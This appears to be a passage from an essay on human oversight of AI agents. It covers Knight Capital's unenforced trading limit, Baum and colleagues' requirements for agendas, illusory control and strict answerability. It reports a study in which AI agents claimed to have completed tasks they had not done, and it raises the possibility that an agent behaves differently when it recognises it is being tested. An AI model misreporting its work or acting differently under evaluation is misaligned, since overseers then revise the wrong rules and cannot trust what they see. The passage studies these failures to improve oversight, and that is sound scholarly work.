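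Overseers can set some restrictions with very little knowledge. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that its unwanted trades were filling, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. A firm-wide limit that automatically stopped orders would have halted the trading even if nobody knew about Power Peg or the eighth server. To set it, Knight's managers would have needed to know only how large a position the firm could bear. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking this kind of automatic threshold.

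Writing a rule takes less knowledge than intervening if the rule limits something a simple device can measure, such as money spent or messages sent. But such limits block good actions along with bad ones. Writing a rule that has to express what the overseer cares about may well take more knowledge than intervening.

Rules of either kind work only if the system obeys them and its records are accurate. Baum and colleagues require that the agenda can express reasons and exceptions, that people can compare the agent's conduct with it, and that revisions take effect quickly. They doubt that current systems meet these requirements, citing *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, in which AI agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed. Someone who judges such an agent's work by its reports will revise the wrong rules. Baum and colleagues conclude that when the stakes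 are high, people should postpone using systems that don't meet the requirements.

### An illusion of control

Agendas, inspection records and revision histories could make an organisation look as if it controlled its AI systems when it doesn't. Baum and colleagues reply to this objection that their account makes the illusion easier to detect. An agenda that gives reasons is visibly different from a list of boxes to tick, and inspecting long sequences of actions is different from filing logs that nobody reads. The person in charge also remains answerable for the outcome, however well she has kept her files. They concede that none of this prevents the illusion.

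The reply is fair, but it depends on someone looking closely, and the people best placed to look often wrote the documents themselves. The tracking condition suggests a more direct test, which is to change a rule in a trial environment and see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it. If the agent declines the same meetings whether or not the agenda protects students, the agenda does not influence those decisions, however well reasoned it is. Passing the test would show only that the agent follows that rule in the trial, where it may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

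### Answerability without fault

Suppose the research leader has written a good agenda and inspected the agent's work carefully, and the agent still reveals a confidential manuscript in a way nobody could have foreseen. On most accounts of blame, including the logical ones, she is not to blame. If no one else is either, there is a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues reply that she is still *answerable*, meaning that the people affected may demand an explanation and she owes them one. They call this answerability *strict* because it doesn't depend on her having done anything wrong.

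When someone demands an answer from her, she can justify the agenda by showing that it was right as it stood. Or she can offer an excuse by admitting that it had a gap and explaining why she could not reasonably have known about it. The question of blame arises only if she can do neither.

The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that a person can be answerable only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did. If the harm was unforeseeable, she had no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by their co-author Maximilian Kiener, who distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. The research leader had no chance to respond when the manuscript went out, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general, and this is enough to make her answerable for a leak.

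Kiener's earlier opportunity is very broad. It is like the driver's opportunity to avoid the truck by staying at home, which was a poor reason to blame her. Such an opportunity is a better reason to ask for an explanation, since having to explain burdens an innocent person much less than blame does. The student or colleague who was harmed also has a good claim to know what happened, whether or not anyone was at fault.

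Strict answerability therefore requires less knowledge than the responsibility that Sterz and colleagues describe, although Baum and Markus Langer co-wrote both papers. An overseer who lacked epistemic access was not effective, and she did not meet the conditions that, according to Sterz and colleagues, together suffice for moral responsibility. Under strict answerability, she may still have to answer for the result. This closes the responsibility gap in one sense, because somebody always owes an account. But it doesn't give her more control, and Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay for the damage.

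It could also be misused. An organisation that wants someone to answer for its AI system could appoint an overseer, give her a stop button and tell her little about what the system does. Faas and colleagues warn that people in such positions can become scapegoats. Baum and colleagues have a partial defence, since they hold that the system's developer can be fully answerable for the same harm and that the overseer's answerability does not reduce the developer's. However, they restrict their account to a single person in charge of one or more agents. They leave open how it applies when several people share oversight, or when the one in charge is an institution, as Knight was.
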